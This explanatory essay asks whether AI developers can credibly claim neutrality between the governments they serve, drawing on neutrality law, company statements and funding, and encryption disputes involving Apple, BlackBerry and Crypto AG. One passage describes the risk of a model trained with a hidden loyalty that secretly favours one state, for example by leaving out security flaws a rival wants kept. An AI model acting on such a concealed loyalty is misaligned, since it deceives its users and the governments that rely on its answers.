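# Can an AI developer credibly claim neutrality between the governments it serves?

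## What would neutrality between governments mean for an AI company?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. They sell to many governments, some of them rivals, but each is tied to a home state, whose law governs its headquarters, staff and main assets. A developer that calls itself neutral claims not to take sides among its government customers despite that tie. The claim covers who gets its models, what the models refuse to do, how the company answers official demands for users' data, and which armed forces it works for. Much depends on what "neutral" means, because a company can be neutral in one sense and partisan in another.

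### One request, three answers

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, both buy the same model from a developer in a third country. Their tax offices use it to draft letters and their ministries to translate documents. Relations then sour, and A's military hackers ask the developer to help them search the software that runs B's power grid for security flaws. What should a neutral company do?

One answer is non-participation, under which a company helps no side with a conflict. The developer refuses A's request. If B learns of the plan and asks for help finding and repairing the same flaws, the developer refuses B too, because defending the grid against A is also part of the conflict. It can probably keep helping the tax offices with their letters, though taxes pay for armies, so it is not clear exactly what counts as helping with the conflict.

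An equal-treatment rule is looser. It lets a company decide which requests to accept, as long as it would give the same answer to any government in the same position. The developer may refuse A's request to search B's grid if it would also refuse to search A's grid for B. It may agree if it would search A's grid for B on the same terms. It may also help B with repairs if it would do as much for A. Much depends on what counts as "the same position". If A has invaded B, or if B is under United Nations sanctions, the developer can argue that their positions differ.

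Neutrality can also mean equal effects on every state. Suppose A has thousands of trained operators and its own AI laboratories, while B has a small team and an old grid. Offering both the same service would help A far more. Refusing both would also affect them unequally, because A would still have its own tools and B would lose the only good help it could buy. A developer aiming at equal effects would have to estimate each state's strength and give the weaker one more, which A would reasonably call taking B's side. No company could do this consistently for nearly two hundred states, so equal effects works better as a criticism of other kinds of neutrality than as a rule.

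All this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer or its cloud partner controls. Because the developer controls access, it can refuse A's request or cut off either state, but its home state can also order it to do so. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the developer, so A would not need to ask. Both states could get the same file on the same terms, and the developer would need to do little to give them equal access. But its only way to keep the model from being used in an attack on the grid would be to train in refusals, which a skilled user can remove. The state with more computers and better engineers would also get more out of the file.

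### Digital Switzerland

Software companies faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. Scott Charney, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, described an attack by one country on another as "one customer attacking another customer". He said either might ask Microsoft for help, so the company had to be Switzerland and stick to defence. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr quotes the remark in *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), a study of what such claims of neutrality amount to.

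The best-known version came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in a speech to the computer-security industry on 14 February 2017. *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (Smith, 2017) called on governments to pledge not to mount cyberattacks on the private sector or on civilian infrastructure. In return, Smith wanted technology companies to pledge to assist and protect customers everywhere and not to help attack customers anywhere, whichever government asked. They would become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland", playing "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". A companion post, Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), added that companies should supply software patches to all users, regardless of who was attacking them or why.

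Smith's position combines two of the senses above, non-participation in offence and equal treatment in defence. In the power grid case, the developer would refuse to help A and then help B close the holes that A was looking for. A would find the company working against it. Smith could still call this neutral because A's own grid would get the same protection, but a strict non-participant would not have worked on either grid.

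In April 2018 a group of companies jointly made a similar promise in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. By early 2019 more than sixty had signed, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Nokia and the Spanish operator Telefónica. They promised to protect all their users, "whether an individual, organization or government", whatever the attacker's motive, and to "not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". Governments are among the users the companies will protect, but the promise about attacks covers only innocent citizens and enterprises, so a signatory that helped A break into B's defence ministry could argue that it had kept its word. Eichensehr reads the promise as a refusal to help with government cyberattacks, "full stop", with no exception for the United States, but also asks in a footnote who decides which civilians are innocent.

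A later statement by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord leaves companies even more room to help governments. The signatories reaffirm a "no offense" principle for the private sector, but they set apart "government-led disruption under clear legal authority" and accept that it may include technical help from companies within legal bounds. Every government writes its own legal authority, so a company that gave such help only under its home state's law would have a one-sided policy. If it gave help under any state's law, it would soon be helping its government customers against each other.

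Eichensehr finds two claims in the Swiss comparison. One is parity, the idea that the companies are governments' equals. This claim has some basis, since Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users at the time, more than the population of China, and Apple's yearly revenue exceeded the Swiss government's. Companies had also done work that states normally do. In 2014 a group of them exposed a Chinese intelligence operation and removed its tools from 43,000 places, with no police force in charge. But companies have no territory, states do not recognise them as sovereign, and they must obey the authorities wherever they operate.

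The other claim is neutrality, which Eichensehr defines as a "most (or perhaps least) favored-nation approach to governments". The term "most favored nation" comes from trade treaties, in which a state promises a partner terms as good as the best it gives anyone else. Applied to companies, it means that a company does for the United States only what it is willing to do for all governments. This is the equal-treatment rule with the home state explicitly included.

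Neutrality could mean treating every government like the most-favoured one or like the least-favoured one. On the most-favoured version, a developer that does something for one government must offer the same to the rest, so if it searched B's grid for A, it would have to offer to search A's grid for B. On the least-favoured version, it offers no government more than it would be willing to do for the one it trusts least. For a developer with a wide range of customers, that could mean withholding much of what its best customers want to buy.

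Eichensehr thinks companies adopt this posture partly for commercial reasons. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned only 47 percent of its revenue in the United States, and Apple earned about 37 percent of its sales revenue there, so a reputation as an arm of the US government would have been bad for business. Eichensehr doubts that the companies will ever be perfectly neutral, and warns that trying to be neutral can make them passive towards governments that attack users. Microsoft had also not committed to treating governments equally in everything it sold. When it said in October 2018 that it would sell AI to the Pentagon, Smith would not say whether China's army could buy all its products too.

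### What the law asks of neutral states

The law that defined Switzerland's neutrality is older than these promises and in some ways much less demanding. It applies during wars between states and governs what the states that stay out may do. Much of it dates from a conference at The Hague, where governments adopted the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V. A companion treaty on naval war forbids a neutral state to supply either side with warships, ammunition or war material.

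Under article 7 of Convention V, however, a neutral state need not stop private exporters from selling arms, or anything else of use to an army or a fleet, to either side. Under article 8, it need not keep the warring parties off telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. If the state does restrict any of these things, article 9 says it must apply the restriction impartially to both sides and ensure that companies owning cables or wireless equipment are impartial as well.

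If A and B go to war and the developer's home state stays neutral, that state need not stop the developer from selling to A alone under article 7. But if the state uses an export control (a legal power to require a licence before a product or technology reaches foreigners) to keep the model from B, article 9 obliges it to restrict A too.

None of this binds the developer directly. The duties fall on "Powers", meaning states, and Eichensehr notes that they apply only during international armed conflict. The companies want a neutrality that also holds in peacetime. The Convention's few provisions on private persons are lenient. Under Articles 16 to 18, citizens of a neutral state are neutral, and they can supply goods or lend money to one side without losing that status, so long as neither they nor the goods come from territory that the other side holds. An arms dealer could sell to only one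 army throughout a war and remain legally neutral. A developer that promises equal treatment is therefore promising much more than the law of neutrality requires of a private business.

The last part of article 9 is the closest the law comes to covering a company, but it is unclear whether an AI model is enough like a telegraph cable to fall under it. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) argues that if the analogy to cables holds for other private networks, neutral countries may have to make sure that private infrastructure services are open to both sides. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries most of the world's payment messages between banks, might then put Belgium in breach of its neutrality by cutting off one side's banks. The paper also reports that in 1999 the US Defense Department distinguished satellites that relay information from satellites that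 generate it, such as those that take pictures. The department thought that supplying generated information to one side might entitle the other to act in self-defence. A model that looks for flaws in a power grid is generating information, so the comparison with a cable seems weak.

Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, would judge whether something is war material by its effect on the course of the war, whatever its form. Tang's examples of what might qualify include AI tools for aiming drones, organising supplies and analysing battlefield data. A government that knowingly approved a private company's sale of such tools to one side could then compromise its own neutrality. Other lawyers resist such a broad reading, and some hold, for instance, that malicious code is closer to communication than to a weapon.

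Tang's article also helps explain impartiality, because lawyers have had to work out what "in the same position" means. It cites the jurist Michael Bothe, who holds that a neutral state may treat the two sides differently as long as the conflict justifies the difference. Robert Kolb and Richard Hyde, whom Tang also quotes, allow a neutral state to keep trading with both sides on pre-war terms, even unequal ones, but not to maintain an extreme imbalance that gives one side no chance to trade. Tang adds that impartiality must hold in effect as well as in intent, which brings equal effects into the law itself.

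Whether states still have to be neutral is disputed. Tang argues that they do, unless duties under the United Nations Charter take precedence or special circumstances excuse a breach. Others think neutrality has become optional, or that a "qualified" form of it lets a state help the victim of an aggressor, as many states have done for Ukraine. A company faces the same choice whenever one government it serves invades another, and no treaty covers its decision.

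### Three tests of a claim to neutrality

Cordey and Kohler distinguish the law of neutrality from neutrality policy, by which they mean the steps a state takes to preserve its neutrality. These steps often go beyond the state's legal duties, and it can reverse them on its own. A company's neutrality is entirely a matter of policy. Other governments will want to know whether it is credible, meaning that they have reason to believe the company will stay neutral when doing so is against its interests. Three tests help to settle that: whether the company has stated a rule in advance, whether it can keep the rule under pressure from its home state, and whether outsiders can check that it does.

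The developer has to set the rule before any request arrives because no two governments are ever in exactly the same position, so a company that wants to say yes to one and no to the other can always cite a difference. B can hold a developer to "We help no government look for flaws in another state's civilian infrastructure", but not to the vaguer "We work with responsible governments". Such a rule fits naturally in the usage policy, the developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. The Tech Accord does fairly well by this standard because the companies published it before any particular request arrived, though the word "innocent" lets each signatory decide case by case.

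Pressure from the home state is harder to withstand. If the developer in the example had its headquarters in A instead of a third country, the government asking for help with B's grid could also take it to court or forbid it to sell to B. Eichensehr notes that a company facing a government's demand must sometimes choose between obeying and leaving the market. Leaving a foreign market is expensive, but leaving home would mean moving the staff, the offices and much of the computing on which the company depends. Even Switzerland informally joined the Western embargo against the Soviet bloc, in Cordey and Kohler's account, after the United States used economic threats and the supply of modern weapons to pressure it.

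Checking matters because a promise can fail without anyone noticing. For decades Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments in more than 120 states, and its Swiss address was part of the appeal. Rodriguez's *Operation RUBICON* recounts that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service controlled the company and that the machines were rigged. Swiss intelligence knew by 1993 at the latest and let the operation run until 2018. An AI model could deceive its buyers in a similar way if it had a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed tendency, trained into the model, to favour a particular actor. If B asked such a model to check B's grid for flaws, B could not easily tell whether the model had left out the ones that A wanted to keep.

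## Whose side do AI developers say they are on?

The companies that signed the Tech Accord promised to protect all their customers. AI developers started with a broader and vaguer promise to benefit everybody, and several have since said they also want particular states to end up ahead of others.

### Missions for all of humanity

OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015 with the stated goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the announcement with a slightly different ending, "as is possible safely". Under that wording, a developer can still refuse somebody on safety grounds.

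In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning the duty to put another party's interests first, was to humanity. It promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Artificial general intelligence here means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The project would not have to be American, so a laboratory in Shanghai could in principle qualify, though OpenAI would judge its values.

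Anthropic's purpose is just as universal. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trustees who choose most of its directors are meant to include experts in national security, where people usually work for one country.

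Neither company has promised neutrality by saying this. A developer can believe that humanity will do best if one group of states leads in AI, and favour those states for that reason. OpenAI did this openly in a 2025 paper on security, which called the company's mission global but said that "working closely with the U.S. government best advances democratic AI". This preference fits the mission only if an American lead is good for people elsewhere, and a government that doubts this has no reason to find the mission reassuring.

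### "Democratic AI"

OpenAI set out its preference most fully in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). It offers help with data centres inside the partner country, a customised ChatGPT for its citizens, and a joint fund for local start-ups. Partners in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government and offers it to countries that would rather build on "democratic AI rails" than on authoritarian versions of the technology. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI.

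Three months later OpenAI released two open-weight models that anyone could download on the same terms. OpenAI was treating governments equally in this case because it expected that to help one of them, the United States. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described AI models as "a form of soft power" and said that free ones would give "swing states" a reason to build on democratic AI. It also said the release fitted US policy priorities.

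The word "democratic" is hard to define. In OpenAI's examples, people choose how to work with AI, governments do not use it to increase their control over the population, and companies compete freely. These examples ought to rule out some customers, but the programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. According to OpenAI, the first group of countries in a related education programme included Kazakhstan and Jordan, which few would call democracies, as well as Estonia and Greece.

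The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes technology carries values, so spreading democratic AI abroad is itself a security measure. On that view, the Emirates are better off with American AI than with Chinese AI, whoever governs them. The article also points out that friendly states are potential customers for OpenAI. If Altman is right, "democratic" describes where the technology comes from, and a buyer learns little from the label about what OpenAI would refuse to do for a government.

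### A lead for the democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in more detail for taking sides. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure their chip supply, build up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with a growing circle of countries that supported them. Amodei hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually see more advantage in joining than in competing.

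The plan depends on the chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled markets with a capable model that had cost little to train, and some observers concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied that well-enforced controls "are the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips", according to The Next Web. He thought that China could match the United States if it got the chips, leaving the world with two AI powers, and that the United States and its allies might otherwise keep a lead. In July 2026, *Anthropic's lonely island*, in Axios, reported that he was still calling for tighter limits on chip sales to authoritarian governments. But he also called less capable open models "a public good" and said that banning American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile states. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers follows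 the same reasoning as the chip controls.

The entente could be written as an equal-treatment rule that gives the same help to any government that meets a democratic standard. Someone would have to apply that standard, however, which would be awkward for a developer with customers in the Gulf. Anthropic has sided with democracies as a group, but Amodei's argument does not commit it to obeying Washington. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US government has treated the company as an opponent, and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, later said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter".

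Google has moved in the other direction. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, it published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The list applied equally to every government, including the Pentagon, so it came close to Eichensehr's least-favoured-nation version of neutrality. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post the same day, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

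### Independence as a selling point

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, announced its own computing service in June 2025 and pitched it to governments and companies that wanted an alternative to American and Chinese providers. Many of its models have open weights, which protect buyers better than a promise would. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes that Mistral's assistant has a solid share of the French market but that such local firms cannot match the scale of the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

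An AI developer that is independent of Washington and Beijing is still on a side. Mistral is French, and a ministry in Algiers or Ankara might worry about France more than about the United States.

### Chinese developers and Chinese law

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, talk less about geopolitics. DeepSeek's public motto is about unravelling the mystery of AGI, and Alibaba's mission is to make it easy to do business anywhere. All three have released open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that China could not remain a follower in AI forever. That remark is patriotic, but it is about who invents the technology and doesn't address which governments should have it. In February 2025 Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attended a meeting that President Xi Jinping held with business leaders.

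Chinese law partly settles the question for these companies. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Article 36 forbids them to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. A Chinese developer therefore could not lawfully promise to answer every government's demands for such data on the same terms.

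The practical reach of these duties is less clear. The Chinese government says that it does not ask companies to break the laws of other countries, and the intelligence law requires agencies to respect people's rights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a harsher view. It holds that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of control and competition. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's July 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, quotes that passage to explain American policy. The laws show that Beijing could demand help from DeepSeek, but not that it has done so.

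American developers have duties to their government too. Fried reports that an executive order of June 2026 requires them to give federal agencies access to new models before release. But when the government excluded Anthropic from defence work as a supply-chain risk, Anthropic could sue. A judge in San Francisco blocked the measure in March 2026, although a court in Washington declined to suspend it the following month. A Chinese company would find it much harder to fight state security in open court. Foreign users can reduce this problem by running Chinese developers' published weights on their own computers, which need not send any data to China, but the model could still have a hidden loyalty.

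### Who pays

Several of these developers have taken money from states, including foreign states that are not democracies. The Statesman's *Explained* lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among OpenAI's major investors, though Microsoft, with about 27 percent, and the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent, held the largest stakes after a restructuring in October 2025. MoneyWeek's *OpenAI starts IPO process with SEC filing* put OpenAI's value at around $852 billion at the end of March 2026, when it closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital.

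Anthropic hesitated longer over Gulf money. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that keeping bad people from ever benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $30 billion round. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC was a leader of the round, MGX was a co-leader, and the Qatar Investment Authority also invested.

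These funds' shares give them little formal control. Under the structure in Anthropic's filing, the trustees elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The funds have influence because they can invest in the next funding round, which matters to a developer that spends as much as Anthropic does.

States also help with infrastructure. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, is an investor in Mistral, and in May 2025 the two joined MGX and the chip-maker Nvidia in a plan for a large data-centre campus near Paris. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some local governments in China were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, and that Alibaba was among the companies to benefit. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba bought about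 36 percent of Moonshot, so state ownership explains less about DeepSeek and Moonshot than the law does.

Foreign sales are the other tie. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), citing Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. About a third of it came from outside the United States, according to the Eastmoney wire item *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That would be roughly $1.5 billion. The 2025 total is already out of date, since Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 alone. Still, Anthropic depended on its home market more than Alphabet did in 2017. OpenAI also has many users abroad. Altman said in February 2026 that India alone had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users.

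### Two commercial pulls

AI developers want their home government as a customer, though the sums are small so far. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic that ceiling, spread over two years, came to about 4 percent of one year's revenue. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of its chatbot for one dollar, which suggests they wanted the relationship more than the income.

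The US government matters more as a protector and a threat. OpenAI needed its cooperation for the Abu Dhabi project and publicly thanked President Trump for making the deal possible. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, by Dina's account, including about $250 billion with three American companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It could not easily move that computing abroad to escape a US order. In June 2026 the US government used an export control to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to take them offline for everyone for nearly three weeks.

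Foreign buyers push developers in the opposite direction. A French government advisory council called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", Fried reports, and David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift toward models made in their own countries. Developers have responded by promising foreign customers more control. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", adapted to local laws and values. A data centre in the buyer's own country keeps the data there, but an American company is still bound by American law. The buyer is therefore better protected against foreign spying than against an export order.

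This pull is weaker than the complaints suggest, because few buyers have alternatives. Froman puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries, though Froman thinks China's figure is probably too low. A government can resent its supplier for years without leaving, and a developer that knows this can favour its home state with little risk of losing customers.

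### Who claims what

None of these companies has made a promise like Brad Smith's. DeepSeek and Moonshot come closest to neutrality, since they offer the same files to everyone and ask for no political loyalty. But they have mostly avoided the subject. They have not stated a rule in advance that a foreign government could hold them to, and Chinese law would override any rule that conflicted with it.

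Anthropic, Google and Mistral say they take a side. Anthropic wants democracies to win and has a strategy for it, Google says more briefly that democracies should lead, and Mistral supports European independence. Governments that these companies don't favour at least know it, though Anthropic's Gulf investors show that a company can oppose authoritarian governments and still want their money.

Alibaba and OpenAI tell different audiences different things. Alibaba offers customers everywhere an easy way to do business, while its annual reports warn American investors that the Chinese government may intervene in its operations. OpenAI has described its open models to Washington as American soft power. In January 2026 it told governments abroad that its programme was "aligned with local needs, institutions, and priorities", and in June it told the general public that it did not want power "concentrated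 among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Critics at home have noticed the first message most. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT objects to the company's close ties to US politics. OpenAI may believe all three statements, but a foreign ministry that reads them together cannot tell which one the company would act on if Washington asked it to cut the ministry off.

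## What did encryption disputes show about treating every government alike?

A company's past conduct is a better guide than its statements to what it will do when a government presses it, and companies that sell encryption have a long record of responding to such pressure. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Police and intelligence agencies often ask these companies for keys or for another way to read the data. Each request raises the question of whether the company would give another government the same answer.

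### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook had used and that belonged to his employer, the county. The county agreed to a search, but nobody, including Apple, had the passcode. iPhones add delays after repeated wrong guesses and can erase their data after ten. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software without these protections, so that the FBI could try passcodes by computer. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective.

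Apple refused the same day in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). It said it had given the FBI the data it held, but that it had put the contents of iPhones "out of our own reach" and considered a backdoor too dangerous to create.

The letter was mostly about the safety of iPhone users, but in court papers Apple warned that if it built the tool for the FBI, foreign governments would demand it too. Justice Department lawyers replied that any such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. They also doubted that Apple was resisting foreign governments at all. China had asked for information on more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015, and Apple had produced data 74 percent of the time.

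In its reply, Apple (2016) called these figures misleading because China's requests had not forced it to write software that weakened its own products. It denied making "special accommodations" for China and said it used the same security protocols everywhere and followed the same standards for police requests. Apple was stating an equal-treatment rule in a dispute with its own government.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the tool could be limited to one phone. The government said that Apple could tie the software to the identifier of Farook's phone, and that no other iPhone would run it without Apple's electronic signature. Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, but said that adapting it to another phone would take minutes. If Apple was right, once it had written the software it could no longer tell the next government that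 the job was too burdensome.

No court settled the matter. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report*, filed on 28 March 2016, said that the government had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple. The judge withdrew the order. US attorney Eileen Decker said the government had dropped the case solely because a third party had helped to unlock the phone, according to DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016).

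Officials in Beijing or Moscow could see that Apple was willing to fight its home state in public over a terrorist's phone, which showed independence at considerable sacrifice. But they could also see that Apple had never said it was unable to help. Apple didn't know the passcode, but it controlled the signature that iPhones require before they accept new software, so a court could have forced it to comply.

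### Britain and iCloud backups

The British dispute concerned data that Apple stores on its servers. Under the standard protection for iCloud, Apple's storage service, the company keeps the keys to users' backups and photos and can open them if a court requires it. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys to most of this data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data regardless of who asks.

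In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the notice covered the data of Apple users worldwide, so Britain was claiming power over the backups of people in other countries.

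In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Its support page said that ten categories of their data, including backups, photos and notes, would get only standard protection, and that Apple would never build a backdoor. iMessage and FaceTime kept their full encryption. Apple could not switch the setting off for Britons who already used it, so it said it would give them time to do so themselves. It had not set a deadline by 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

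The US government defended Apple, or at least Americans, against the British order. President Trump compared the order to something you hear about with China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have opened the encrypted data "of American citizens". According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the British court that hears such cases, the *Financial Times* then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September 2025, and British officials told the paper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. The new order covers only Apple's customers in the UK, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*.

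Apple's first legal claim lapsed in October 2025, and the company brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which officials had refused to confirm or deny for almost two years. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its text remains secret. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

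After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a serious objection to Apple's approach, because a company that refuses every government alike also overrides those that have a warrant and a democratic mandate.

The outcome gives other governments reason for both confidence and doubt. As far as outsiders can tell, Apple built nothing that would open a Brazilian or Indian user's backup for the British government. But it did make new British users' backups readable again under a warrant, and Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. Any state with a large enough market could try the same. People outside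 Britain and the United States benefited when the Home Office narrowed its order, but only because the US government had bargained on behalf of Americans. A government with less influence over Britain could not have counted on the same result.

Secrecy made the doubt worse. Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. A foreign ministry cannot know whether Apple has received similar orders elsewhere and quietly obeyed them.

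### Concessions in India, the Gulf and China

In 2010, BlackBerry phones, made by the Canadian company Research In Motion, were popular with officials and business people, partly because their messages were hard to intercept. That summer the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia threatened to block some BlackBerry services, and India gave the company a deadline to provide access to them. Research In Motion told customers that it applied one global standard to such demands and made no special deals with any country.

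The Gulf states dropped their threats after talks whose terms neither side published. By early 2011 the company had given India a way to intercept consumer messages, but it still refused access to corporate email. It said each corporate customer created its own keys and the company had no copies. In 2015 Pakistan demanded access to the corporate service. BlackBerry announced it would leave the country, and Pakistan then dropped the demand.

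BlackBerry resisted government demands for access to corporate email but gave way on consumer messages, whose encryption it controlled. Canada, its home state, may have had the most access. In 2016 Vice reported that Canadian police had held the global key to consumer messages since 2010, though court records did not show how they got it. BlackBerry could still argue that it followed one standard, since it gave lawful access wherever it could. But it did not publish its agreements, so India could not tell whether Saudi Arabia had a better one.

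Apple's record in China is harder to reconcile with what it told the US court in 2016. In February 2018 it handed its iCloud operation in mainland China to GCBD, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, because Chinese law required local storage and a local operator. It also moved the keys for those accounts from the United States to China. Before then, Chinese police had to go through the American legal system to get an account's contents. Apple said that it had argued against the change and lost, and that closing iCloud in China would have been worse for its customers there.

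Apple can say that it followed its rule. Under standard protection it keeps the keys everywhere, it obeys local law on the data it holds, and it says it has never built a backdoor for anyone. However, the same protocol gives much weaker protection where the state owns the operator. Apple says Advanced Data Protection is available everywhere outside Britain, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* points out that Apple's support pages do not specify whether users of the Chinese service can turn it on.

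Apple challenged government demands in court in the United States and Britain. In China, it had little choice except to accept the terms or close the service. A company that resists by every lawful means will therefore resist open governments hardest, because they allow more ways to resist. Other states could conclude that they would get more from Apple by giving it fewer ways to challenge their demands.

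### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made secure cipher machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. The other companies made their concessions under pressure, but Crypto AG acted on the orders of its hidden owners, the CIA and West German intelligence, which had jointly bought it in 1970. Customers chose their own keys, but the weakened machines scrambled messages in patterns that repeated often enough for American codebreakers to work them out. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF described the operation, drawing on the CIA's internal history.

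The owners used this against customers in conflicts. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's messages. Argentina grew suspicious, and the company sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who told officials that the Americans had probably broken an older speech scrambler but that the main machine was still safe. Argentina kept buying from the company. In the 1970s, an engineer had apparently repaired the machines of another customer, Syria, on his own initiative, and the company dismissed him after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages.

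Customers almost always drew the wrong conclusions from the company's behaviour. It sold to all sides and sent salesmen who mostly believed in the product. Iran arrested one of them, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing to confess. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected that the company had ties to the West. That suspicion protected them, and no amount of visible even-handedness would have been a good reason to drop it.

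### Why design worked better than promises

In these disputes, companies' responses depended more on what they were able to do than on what they had promised. BlackBerry kept refusing access to corporate email, for which it had no keys. Apple could not open the accounts of Britons who had already turned on Advanced Data Protection, even after it withdrew the feature. When a company held the keys, as Apple did for ordinary iCloud accounts in China, the government got access or came much closer to it. The San Bernardino phone was an intermediate case, because Apple could not read the data but could have written software to help the FBI do so.

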